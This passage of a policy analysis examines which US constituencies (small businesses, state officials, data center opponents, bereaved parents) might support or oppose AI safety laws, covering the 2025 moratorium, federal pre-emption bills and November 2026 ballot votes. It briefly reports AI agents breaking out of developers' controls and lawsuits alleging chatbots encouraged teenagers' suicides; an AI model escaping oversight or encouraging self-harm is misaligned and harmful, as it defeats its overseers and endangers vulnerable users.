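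Less than two weeks earlier, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had published a survey, *Empowering Small Business* (2026). According to the survey, 66 percent of small businesses now use AI, up from 23 percent in 2023. Of those users, 78 percent said limiting their access to AI would slow their growth. Six in ten small businesses worried about lawsuits and compliance costs from differing state laws on privacy and AI.

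These numbers probably do show that small firms value AI, but they are much weaker evidence about AI safety rules, which would limit a small firm's access only if they led a developer to delay or withhold a model. The finding about state laws combines privacy with AI, so it can't show how many owners worry about AI laws, let alone laws for frontier developers. Inflation was the top answer to the survey's question about business challenges in general, at 32 percent.

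The Chamber uses the survey to promote its position. Tomkowitz cited it in testimony to the New York City Council against the city's AI bills, including one that would have required outside validation of AI systems before sale. The same testimony supported protecting employees and contractors who report public safety concerns in good faith. Since the Chamber can accept whistleblower protection, it might not oppose a narrow frontier AI law.

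Another group, the Connected Commerce Council, runs a campaign whose first demand is a national framework that pre-empts state AI laws. The campaign's website, *AI at Work*, reports that 53 percent of small businesses use AI, 13 points below the Chamber's figure. Different definitions of a small business or of AI use can alone produce a gap that large. The council also reports that 82 percent of the users have seen revenue gains, but growing firms may be quicker to buy new tools, and owners are poor judges of what caused a good year.

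The website does not name the campaign's funders, but Politico reported in 2022 that Google and Amazon were financing the council. The site features in most detail a Virginia maker of breast pump bags, which uses Google's and Amazon's AI to edit photographs, among other tasks. The owner may well be sincere about the benefits, but the arrangement resembles Uber's use of its riders.

Small-business groups that want stricter AI rules are much harder to find. No association of restaurants, shops or similar local firms spoke on either side at Colorado's hearing. Their absence is weak evidence of what owners think, because few owners can attend a hearing at the state capitol on a Tuesday afternoon.

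### Local business as a defender of AI safety rules

Local employers have the political reach that AI safety advocates lack. They are in every district, and both parties court them. They are also well organised, through long-lived chambers of commerce and trade associations.

Local employers have almost no stake in AI safety rules, since the catastrophe the rules are meant to prevent would hurt a local firm no more than its neighbours. Where employers do have a stake, as in Colorado, it has mostly led them to seek lighter duties. Their aims overlap with AI safety only in places, chiefly in better information from developers and a fairer division of liability. The durability of their associations could therefore work against the rules, because the associations will still be there to support repeal if a national group persuades them that state AI laws are a threat.

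The more realistic goal is to keep local business neutral. That means leaving duties on deployers out of frontier laws and resisting bills that combine deployer and frontier rules, since the 2018 banking law showed that a bill easing rules for small firms can ease them for large ones too. To win active support, legislators would have to give local firms a benefit they would want to keep. If developers had to report serious incidents to their business customers as well as to the state, a hospital or manufacturer that relied on those warnings would have its own reason to oppose ending them.

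## The fight over blocking state AI laws

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The moratorium was much blunter than the proposal small-business owners brought to Congress fifteen months later, which was to replace state AI laws with one national framework. The groups that opposed the moratorium had little in common except that each had state laws it wanted to keep.

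### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to President Trump's "One Big Beautiful Bill" in May 2025. It would have barred states from enforcing laws that regulated AI models or automated decisions, except laws that treated AI like any other technology. Congress offered no federal rules in their place. The House passed the bill on 22 May by a single vote.

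Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, but a budget bill needs only a simple majority. Each provision of a budget bill must affect federal spending or revenue, so Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal money for broadband. A state that took its share of a new $500 million fund would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws.

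State officials objected at every stage. In May, 40 attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress opposing the moratorium. In June, 260 state legislators from all 50 states did the same. In late June, Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders and 16 other Republican governors praised the rest of Trump's bill but asked the Senate to drop the moratorium. Child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media warned that states would lose their laws on chatbots and sexual deepfakes.

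The 47 Democratic senators needed four Republicans to remove the provision. The most important was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a state with an industry-specific AI law to protect.

### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

In March 2024 Tennessee's governor, Bill Lee, signed the Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security Act, or ELVIS Act, in a Nashville honky-tonk. Both chambers had passed the bill with no votes against. A 1984 state law, passed after disputes over Elvis Presley's image, already gave people control over the commercial use of their name and likeness. The new act extended that protection to their voice, including simulations of it. It also let people sue anyone who distributes software whose main purpose is to copy a particular person's voice or likeness without permission. Record companies can sue on behalf of artists they have under exclusive contract.

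The governor's office credited the music industry with more than 61,000 jobs in Tennessee and $5.8 billion of the state's economy. The industry seems to have limited reach, since most other states have nothing comparable, but it mattered a great deal to Tennessee senator Marsha Blackburn, whose vote was in doubt. In May 2025 she chaired a Senate hearing on deepfakes, where the country singer Martina McBride testified about the harm voice cloning does to artists. Blackburn said at the hearing that Tennessee needed its protections until Congress passed something to replace them.

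Tennessee might have argued that the act applied to software in general and so fell outside the moratorium, but the musicians couldn't be sure that a court would agree.

### The compromise that failed

On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn and Cruz announced a deal. The pause would last five years instead of ten, and states could keep enforcing laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name, voice or likeness, provided these laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A company that sold voice-cloning software could have argued in court that the ELVIS Act placed such a burden on its product.

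Child-safety advocates and others objected that the condition would cancel out the exemptions. On Monday Blackburn abandoned the deal, saying it could still let technology companies exploit children, creators and conservatives, and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing an amendment to remove the whole provision. The Senate adopted the amendment at about four o'clock on Tuesday morning.

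The margin greatly exaggerates how many senators opposed pre-emption. Cruz and every other Republican except Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted for removal. Once Blackburn had changed sides, the moratorium would probably have lost anyway, and few senators wanted to be on record supporting a doomed provision that their own governors disliked. The music industry's interests may not fully explain Blackburn's choice. Five weeks later she announced a campaign for governor of Tennessee, and a governor would benefit from states keeping their authority over AI.

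### Why so many groups joined

eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* attributes the moratorium's collapse to state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans. Parents' groups and populist conservatives campaigned alongside them. Each could oppose the moratorium for the sake of a different law. A musician did not need an opinion on chatbots, and a governor who wanted to keep a deepfake law did not have to approve of California's plans for frontier models.

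Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, pointed to the limit of this alliance: "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want." A bill that sets rules requires agreement on which companies to cover, what they must do and which agency will enforce it, and the alliance can lose supporters over each of these decisions.

American law-making also favours the side trying to block a change, as Leech and colleagues found. 41 senators can usually block an ordinary bill. This advantage protected state AI laws in 2025, but it also makes it harder for Congress to pass a strong federal AI law.

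The result still mattered for AI safety because it left states free to pass their own laws. California enacted SB 53 less than three months after the vote, and New York and Illinois followed. The musicians and governors who had helped bring about that result mostly did not have frontier models in mind.

### Pressure without a statute

Republican leaders tried again that autumn. Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025) reported in November that they were circulating new language to stop states from enforcing AI laws and hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Thirty-six attorneys general objected, and that attempt failed too (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026).

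Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and it denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. It also asked for a draft federal law that would spare state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure and governments' own use of AI. Those exceptions gave some members of the 2025 coalition less reason to fight.

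A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the privacy group's objections to federal moves against state AI laws. In March the White House published a framework calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which only Congress could enact. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement that would make laws like Colorado's AI act yield where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to pre-empt state law.

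Lawsuits can push a state to change its AI law even without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its 2024 act before any court had decided the suits from xAI and the Justice Department. Local employers had also wanted changes, so the federal suit was at most one cause among several.

### An exchange instead of a ban

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Unlike the moratorium, it offered federal rules in return for pre-empting state laws. The sponsors argued that AI policy will last only if both parties write it, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

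Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and hire outside auditors licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office. CAISI's authorised budget would have risen from $15 million to $100 million a year, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). State attorneys general could have received companies' confidential reports and shared enforcement with the federal government.

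In exchange, states would have lost the power for three years to enforce laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the text did not distinguish between federalising a law and pre-empting it. The draft would also have blocked a California law that makes developers summarise their training data, and part of another that requires watermarks on AI-generated images, audio and video.

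The draft left states free to regulate how people use AI after its release. In *Congress Should Do Something*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2026) doubted that courts would keep to that division. No earlier statute used the phrase "specifically regulating", but judges who interpret similar wording tend to look at what a law does rather than how its drafters describe it. For example, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law left to the federal government.

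The same reasoning could apply to laws unrelated to catastrophe. Idaho, for example, regulates companies that operate chatbots for children. If an operator could comply only by retraining the model, a court might treat the law as a rule on development and set it aside. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly have blocked parts of a Texas law against AI systems built to produce child sexual abuse material.

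### Who rejected the draft

More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing any pre-emption of state AI laws, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights objected that the draft left out civil rights. A House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment".

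The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports further, conflicting objections. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, thought the audits were too aggressive and worried about trade secrets. Public Citizen, a consumer group, feared the government would not have enough staff to enforce them. Two union leaders gave the bill a "hard no", and Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called pre-emption a "non-starter". Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complained that the bill traded away child-safety, civil rights and consumer laws "for nothing in return".

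The draft offered something in return only to people who care about frontier models. A group that works on housing discrimination gains nothing when a developer has to report a stolen model. Groups that had wanted the same result in 2025 now wanted different concessions, and the sponsors could not include them all in one bill.

AI safety groups had more reason to bargain. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had run advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan not to support a ban on state laws, called pre-emption a "generational mistake". The Alliance for Secure AI also opposed it but praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI, but judged that passing it unchanged would do more harm than good.

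### Narrower pre-emption and new supporters

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes much narrower pre-emption. States could not impose new duties on developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. They could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI and apply their general laws.

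The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that no state has. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90. The company could challenge an order before an administrative judge and then in court.

Several safety groups changed their position. *What They're Saying*, published by Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, quotes Bullock calling the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Encode, which had sponsored SB 53 in California, called the bill a step in the right direction, even though it would pre-empt laws like SB 53. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, praised it similarly but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. That worry is sensible, because the bill gives officials 180 days to write its main rules,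 and the regulators who implemented Dodd-Frank missed most of their deadlines.

Trahan's office selected these endorsements, so they cannot show how many groups still objected, but they do suggest that safety advocates and state officials want different things. An advocate can accept the end of a state law if the federal one is stronger, while a state legislator who wants to write the next law would lose that chance even if the federal rule is good.

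| Proposal | What states would lose | Federal rules in return |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Enforcement of most AI-specific laws for ten years | None |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating" development for three years | Safety plans, incident reports, licensed auditors |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers in three areas of catastrophic risk | Similar duties, plus emergency orders |

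The narrower clause is a fairer bargain, but it separates AI safety laws from other state laws, whose supporters protected both in 2025. Musicians and child-safety groups have little reason to fight a bill that leaves the laws they support alone. If a later Congress kept the narrow pre-emption and weakened the federal duties, only a few safety groups and three state governments might object.

### The states' appeal and Anthropic's bill

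In September, attorneys general asked Congress to regulate AI. ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026) reports that their letter followed incidents in which AI agents had broken out of their developers' controls. (The published list of signatories comes to 24 states, counting New York.) The attorneys general wanted federal oversight of safety testing, along with international cooperation on the pace of AI development. They said they were already trying to hold frontier developers accountable under existing state laws.

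This is the best evidence that some state officials care about AI safety beyond their own authority. But the coalition had shrunk. Many Republicans and Democrats had signed the 2025 letter against the moratorium, while Oklahoma's Gentner Drummond was the only Republican attorney general to sign this one. The midterm elections were six weeks away, which may have discouraged other Republicans from criticising a government of their own party. Even so, the pattern is consistent with Republicans being more willing to help block a law than to ask for one.

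The next proposal came from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that safety advocates thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a licence. The government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary act first and defend the order afterwards.

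Even Anthropic, a developer that wanted federal safety rules, ran into the same dispute over how much state law to override. Its bill would have overridden some state laws, but the company said that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

### Where the issue stood in December 2026

Congress had still not pre-empted state AI laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January, it will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

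The terms are moving in the states' favour. On 19 November, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan called for "floor preemption", Broadband Breakfast reports. A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed, while a ceiling stops them from going further than the national rule. If Congress gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, California could shorten that to 24 hours under a floor but not under a ceiling.

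A federal floor would settle the states' main objection but give companies much less of the uniformity they want. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept pre-emption, and Trump would have to sign the bill. Courts would also have to decide whether the state or federal law protects people more when, say, a state requires faster reports but weaker audits.

### The case for one national standard

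A frontier model is the same product in every state, so a developer that changes its model to comply with California law changes it for Texans, who can't vote in California. Having several sets of state rules can also add paperwork without improving safety. This complaint has limited force against the three existing safety laws, because New York and Illinois built on California's law. It would be stronger if 20 states each wrote their own audit standards.

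Bullock's argument depends more on what states can do. Illinois requires audits, but its law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them, and companies choose and pay their own auditors. Auditors could therefore compete to be the least demanding. A federal office could license auditors, set minimum standards and revoke licences. California's SB 53 has a similar weakness, since xAI complies with it by publishing a plan that Bullock describes as cursory and general.

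The federal government will also act on national security whether or not Congress passes a law. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock objected that officials had improvised with powers designed for other purposes and given the company no due process. A federal statute could specify when the government may stop a model and how a company can appeal.

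These are good reasons for federal rules, but weaker reasons to abolish state ones. A federal office can have legal power and rarely use it. Bullock notes that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety. If state laws had already lapsed, a reluctant secretary could leave the country with strong rules but little enforcement. Setting a federal minimum that states could exceed, or delaying pre-emption until the new system works, would reduce that risk, though rules would vary more between states.

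### State officials as a constituency

State officials have a clear stake because pre-emption takes away powers they use. They are already organised through national associations of governors, legislators and attorneys general, and they can reach every member of Congress. Unlike most interest groups, an attorney general can also enforce an AI safety law against a developer and defend it in court against the federal government.

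State officials' interest in protecting their authority also lasts, because each new governor or attorney general inherits the same office and usually wants to keep its powers. Individual officials may change sides, especially if they seek higher office or the president's support, but in 2025 Republican officials opposed a Republican president's bill because they wanted to protect state authority.

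This constituency's weak point is its fit with AI safety rules, because officials who defend a state's right to regulate AI have not promised to use it. California could keep its authority and still repeal SB 53, just as Colorado gave up most of its first AI act. States also do not defend local control as a principle, since California and Illinois have pre-empted their own cities.

State officials are therefore dependable allies against a moratorium that blocks state AI laws without replacing them, but their support is uncertain in a negotiation over federal safety rules. Some would reject a stronger national law to keep their freedom to legislate, and others might accept a weak one that preserved it.

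Congress could give state attorneys general a reason to defend the federal duties by letting them help enforce them. Under the FRONTIER Act, attorneys general who opt in would receive incident reports and could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The June draft would have weakened that incentive, because the federal government could have paused a state's lawsuit by filing its own.

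## Residents against data centers

State officials oppose pre-emption to keep their powers over AI. People who live near proposed data centers want to keep a very large building out of their town, which is a more concrete aim. They won nearly all of the local votes in November 2026.

A data center is a warehouse full of computers. AI developers train and run their models in data centers, but cloud storage and cryptocurrency also add to demand (Scott 2026, *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts*).

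### The votes of November 2026

*Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), a tally for the election reference site Ballotpedia, lists 41 local votes on data centers held on 3 November. Opponents won 40 of them. Ohio held 21, Illinois seven, Maine four, Kansas three, and six other states one each.

| What the measure would do | Number | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban all data centers | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Approved |
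| Ban large ones, or all with narrow exceptions | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Approved |
| Pause development for six months | 3 | Maine | Approved |
| Apply zoning to areas outside towns | 2 | Ohio | Approved |
| Require voter approval for big projects | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin | Approved |
| Require financial guarantees in return for tax breaks | 1 | Ohio | Approved |
| Express opposition (advisory) | 2 | Illinois | Approved |
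| Express support (advisory) | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio | Rejected |
| Rezone or open land for data centers | 5 | Ohio (4), Nevada | Rejected |
| Uphold a village's terms for talks with a developer | 1 | Ohio | Rejected |
| Add a review of industrial projects | 1 | North Dakota | Rejected |

In the industry's one success, shown in the last row, voters in Harwood, North Dakota, declined to require an extra review for industrial developments, including data centers.

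Totals vary by outlet. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) uses Ballotpedia's figure and also draws on CNBC and Semafor. *Voters reject data centers in local ballot initiatives* (Teale, 2026) reports "more than 40 votes" and a single win for data centers. Redbud Consulting's results tracker, *Data Centers on the Ballot*, covered 45 measures. The day after the election, it showed opponents winning 33, leading in six and losing one, with no results yet for the other five, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*.

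Part of the confusion comes from counting different things. Wilmington, Ohio, voted on four measures, so there were fewer towns than votes. Some lists also include elections to remove local officials, which helps explain why *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) mentions 13 states and Ballotpedia only ten. In each count, Harwood was the only loss for opponents.

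Nine of the 41 measures were advisory, so the score overstates their legal effect. The towns were also atypical, since data centers rarely get onto the ballot unless people are already arguing about them. But national polls also show that most respondents oppose local data centers. In an NBC News exit poll that Stanciuc cites, 76 percent of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community. Gallup found 71 percent opposed to a local AI data center, according to the Washington Examiner's *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers*.

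### A campaign in Wilmington, Ohio

Wilmington, a small city in southwest Ohio, rezoned four parcels of land from rural residential to light industrial for a proposed $6 billion data center. Wilmington Residents for Responsible Development sought a referendum to overturn the change. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* records that the group needed 1,122 valid signatures, equal to 35 percent of the turnout in the last election for governor. It filed 1,529 on 20 March, about a month after local news reported that it was collecting them. In November voters rejected all four rezonings.

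The referendum was formally about land, but residents who fight data centers usually have several complaints. The Times Republican's *Voters across the country reject data centers* (2026) lists energy costs, pollution, water use, noise and the loss of farmland. Many residents expect higher electricity bills when a utility takes on such a large new customer. The noise comes from cooling systems and generators, as Trapnell (2026) explains in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*.

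Residents in other Ohio towns had help from Conserve Ohio, a statewide group that calls on people from both parties. It worked with local leaders to draft ballot language and supported ten cities and villages that wanted to amend their charters to restrict data centers. Ruddock reports that all ten amendments passed, several with more than 70 percent of the vote.

In Piqua, a city of 20,000 in the same part of Ohio, voters also punished the officials responsible. Meta planned a $1 billion data center there that could draw up to 1.4 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. *Piqua special recall election has its roots in a data center dispute* (Mobley, 2026) reports that residents had to take an extra step to vote in the recall. They still removed three city commissioners, including the mayor, and banned data centers. *Piqua voters reject data centers, recall city commissioners*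 (Ali, 2026) describes the result as overwhelming.

Both parties are divided over data centers. According to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026), public opinion turned against data centers across party lines, and candidates of both parties ran advertisements against them. President Trump has defended the industry, but Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, told the state's environmental regulator in September to halt data center permits. Maine's Democratic governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a bill that would have paused construction until November 2027, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Her successor, also a Democrat, wants a pause.

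### Why residents organise easily

Residents have a much smaller free-rider problem than the general public. Suppose a data center would take $30,000 off the value of the house next door, and a petition drive that would stop it costs $20,000. The owner could pay for the whole drive alone and still be $10,000 better off. In practice neighbours share the work, most of which takes only time. Nobody can make this calculation about an AI catastrophe, because no household knows its share of the loss and no petition drive would prevent it.

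Residents can also reach the officials who decide on these projects. *AI Data Centers Top of Mind for Voters as Midterms Approach* (Lord, 2026) reports that in September 2025 four of the five board members in Saline Township, Michigan, rejected a $7 billion AI project that OpenAI, Oracle and the developer Related Digital wanted to build on 575 acres in the township. Opponents needed to persuade only three members, a majority of the board. Where officials side with the developer, residents may still be able to force a referendum. The Wilmington group needed 1,122 signatures, while a separate campaign for a ban across Ohio needed 413,487.

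Each local campaign makes the next one easier. Fortune (2026) describes residents filling once-quiet municipal meetings after reading about similar disputes elsewhere. In November, four Ohio cities banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, the same threshold as in the proposed statewide ban.

Some campaigns never reach a vote. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land. A Missouri judge ruled that residents of Independence could not hold a referendum on tax incentives for a data center. In Mason, Michigan, the council repealed the rules that residents were challenging, which cancelled the referendum and left the council free to pass new rules. These disputes do not count as defeats in the 40–1 score, though Ballotpedia tracked them.

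### Whether local refusals slow construction

A refusal does not always last. A photograph in Inside Climate News' *Michigan Voters Just Sent a Resounding Message About Data Centers* shows Related Digital building a data center in Saline for Oracle and OpenAI in May 2026, eight months after the Saline Township vote.

Other votes come too late to affect the project that provoked them. In April 2026, 66 percent of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, backed a measure from a local group, Great Lakes Neighbors United, that requires the city to get voters' approval before it creates a large tax incremental district. Such a district uses the extra property tax from a development to pay for costs such as roads and pipes. The measure restricts future data centers, but the city already had one under way with President Trump's backing (Katzenberger, *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center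 referendum*, 2026). Business groups had sued over the referendum, and a judge warned that the result could be invalid (Route Fifty, *Data centers hit the ballot this year*, 2026).

A state government can affect far more construction than a town can. One site already under way in Texas, of 6,400 megawatts, would mostly serve the AI developer Anthropic. The state's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott, wants a moratorium until the legislature passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Stanciuc reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45 percent of planned American capacity. Much of that capacity may still be built, since a restriction can be as mild as a rule about cooling water.

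Before the election, The Week's *The data center backlash* described a halt as unlikely because too many officials wanted a share of the money. Six large technology companies were expected to spend $1 trillion on data centers in 2027. The article also said that few politicians supported a pause, which is less true now that the governors-elect of Texas, Georgia and Maine have all called for one. Opponents have stopped or delayed individual projects, but there is little evidence yet that they have slowed the industry's overall growth.

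### What a ban does for AI safety

A data center ban places no duty on the company that builds an AI model. The measure in Grove City, Ohio, applies to developments of more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day, whereas California's SB 53 applies to the models themselves. A developer could comply with Grove City's rule without testing its model or reporting incidents, by training the same model in another town. Grove City's residents would then face the same risk from the model as everyone else.

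Towns may also lack the power to regulate AI itself. Monterey Park, California, banned data centers in June, but it probably can't make a developer publish a safety plan, because California has pre-empted local rules on frontier AI.

Bans could still help indirectly if enough places adopted them. Developers need large amounts of computing power, and a shortage might slow the arrival of more capable models. In Callander's account of AI policy as a race, that would give officials more time to learn which rules they need, though the delay helps only if legislators use it. Developers could also build in countries with weaker oversight, or reduce the computing power they sell to customers before reducing what they use for training.

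Siting disputes may matter more for their political effect, because they give politicians practice in opposing AI companies and show them that voters approve. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, said after the election that technology executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". The resulting hearings could bring out facts about model safety as well as water use. Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called the revolt against data centers an early tremor of "a much bigger AI earthquake".

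These predictions come from politicians who gain from the revolt, and anger about data centers can just as easily draw political effort away from AI safety. In Georgia, complaints about utility bills helped Democrats win control of the Public Service Commission, which regulates electricity. It can decide who pays for a new power line but has no authority over what an AI model may do. A legislator can also present a vote for a data center moratorium as a vote against AI companies, which reduces the pressure to pass a safety law.

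It is uncertain whether opponents of data centers also want AI safety rules. In a Bowling Green State University poll that Trapnell cites, 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centers. Stanciuc mentions earlier polling in which Ohio voters put AI safety ahead of winning the AI race. If at least half of Ohioans favour safety rules, at least 21 percent must hold both views, because 71 and 50 percent add up to 121 percent. But the two groups would overlap even if the opinions were unrelated. A poll that asked the same people both questions could show whether opponents of data centers are more likely than other Ohioans to favour safety rules.

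The campaigns' own arguments suggest a weak connection to AI safety. Supporters of Monterey Park's ban said it would protect air quality, drinking water and public health and keep electricity and water rates down, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. They could have made the same case against a data center that wasn't used for AI.

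Trump's 2025 executive order called for a federal law that would block many state AI laws but exempt those on data center infrastructure. Under such a law, residents could keep every data center ban they have won, so they would have little reason to help defend SB 53, California's AI safety law.

### What companies and states can offer

Residents' complaints about bills, water and taxes are open to negotiation. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, signed a law in May that bars utilities from passing data centers' costs on to ordinary customers. Before halting permits, Abbott recommended that new data centers in Texas reuse their cooling water and add to the state's electricity supply. The measure in Perry, Ohio, is milder than a ban because it allows large data centers certain tax incentives if they give the community financial guarantees. Terms like these could satisfy many residents without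 making any AI model safer.

Some residents will want the project whatever the terms. Landowners can sell or lease their land, and building trades unions want the construction work. Susan Bourgeois, who leads Louisiana's economic development agency, told NPR that data centers bring much-needed investment to rural areas with shrinking populations. Michigan Public's *Data center disputes have been local. But the midterms might change that* (2026) reports that she heard her first data center pitch, for a huge Meta project, 15 minutes after her appointment, from the head of the local electricity company, which would gain a very large customer.

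Data centers can also reduce public revenue. Texas exempts them from sales tax, which Good Jobs First, a group that monitors corporate subsidies, projects will cost almost $3.3 billion. Matthew Rodriguez, an organizer in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural voters resented giving billions to data centers while their schools closed. A county that collects property tax from a project may view it differently from a state that gives up the sales tax.

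States could also override local bans, as most did when cities tried to regulate Uber and Lyft. Several towns have made their bans hard for a future council to undo, but this doesn't protect them from the state legislature. Edgewater, Florida, put its ban in the city charter, and only voters can lift Monterey Park's. Residents are still in a stronger position than taxi owners were, because the companies cannot easily rally their customers against a ban. Many Uber riders expected to lose a service they used every week, but people who use a chatbot will rarely notice which town refused a data center.

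### Residents as a constituency

Residents are among the strongest groups on siting and among the weaker ones on AI safety:

| Test | On where data centers go | On AI safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| Stake | Large and visible for people nearby | No larger than anyone else's |
| Organisation | Strong once somebody proposes a project | Few local groups have taken it up |
| Reach | Growing, though Ohio held half of November's votes | Wide only if state groups adopt the cause |
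| Fit | Close, since a ban gives them what they want | Weak, since a ban sets no duties for models |
| Staying power | Good where a charter holds the ban | Poor once the local dispute ends |

Staying power is the hardest of these to judge, because most of the campaigns are less than two years old. In at least one place, residents were still angry after the election. WHIO's *Secretary of State responds to possible recall elections over Union data center* (2026) reports that residents of Union, Ohio, were collecting signatures in December to recall city leaders over a data center. But a group that forms to stop one building has little left to do after it wins, and it doesn't have to keep meeting to maintain a ban that is in the charter. Statewide groups such as Conserve Ohio are more likely to last, because developers keep proposing new sites.

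AI safety advocates could look for demands that residents opposed to data centers would also support. For example, a state that gives data centers a tax exemption could limit it to buildings whose main AI customers submit to outside safety audits. Residents who resent the exemption would have a reason to support the condition, and the state would not have to ban anything. But the owner of a data center is often not the company that trains the model, so the law would have to cover the owner's tenants. A developer could also give up the exemption, or take one in a state with looser conditions.

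## Parents, churches and the populist right

Parents who have lost a child after long conversations with a chatbot object to the product itself, while residents who fight data centers object to a building that a developer can put somewhere else. Some church leaders and populist conservatives go further than the parents and want the government to test the most capable models before release, or to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task.

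### Parents and chatbots

Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company's chatbots play fictional characters, and the boy had become attached to one of them. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed, including the claim that the chatbot was a defective product. The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided that question.

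Matthew and Maria Raine brought the first such case against OpenAI in August 2025, over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Matthew Raine told a Senate hearing that September that ChatGPT had encouraged Adam to take his own life (Woolf, *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*). OpenAI has denied responsibility.

Many more suits followed. Tech Justice Law, a legal group that represents families, announced three against OpenAI on one day in October 2026, including one concerning Mathias Habib, who was 15 (Tech Justice Law, 2026). By December there were 33 coordinated suits against the company, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

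On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in separate cases, using the same lawyers and long identical passages. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the claims resemble those Meta had settled with states in August. Seven of the eight are Republicans, and none of those seven had signed the September letter asking Congress for federal oversight of frontier AI testing. Unlike signing that letter, suing a company on behalf of children did not require them to criticise President Trump's AI policy.

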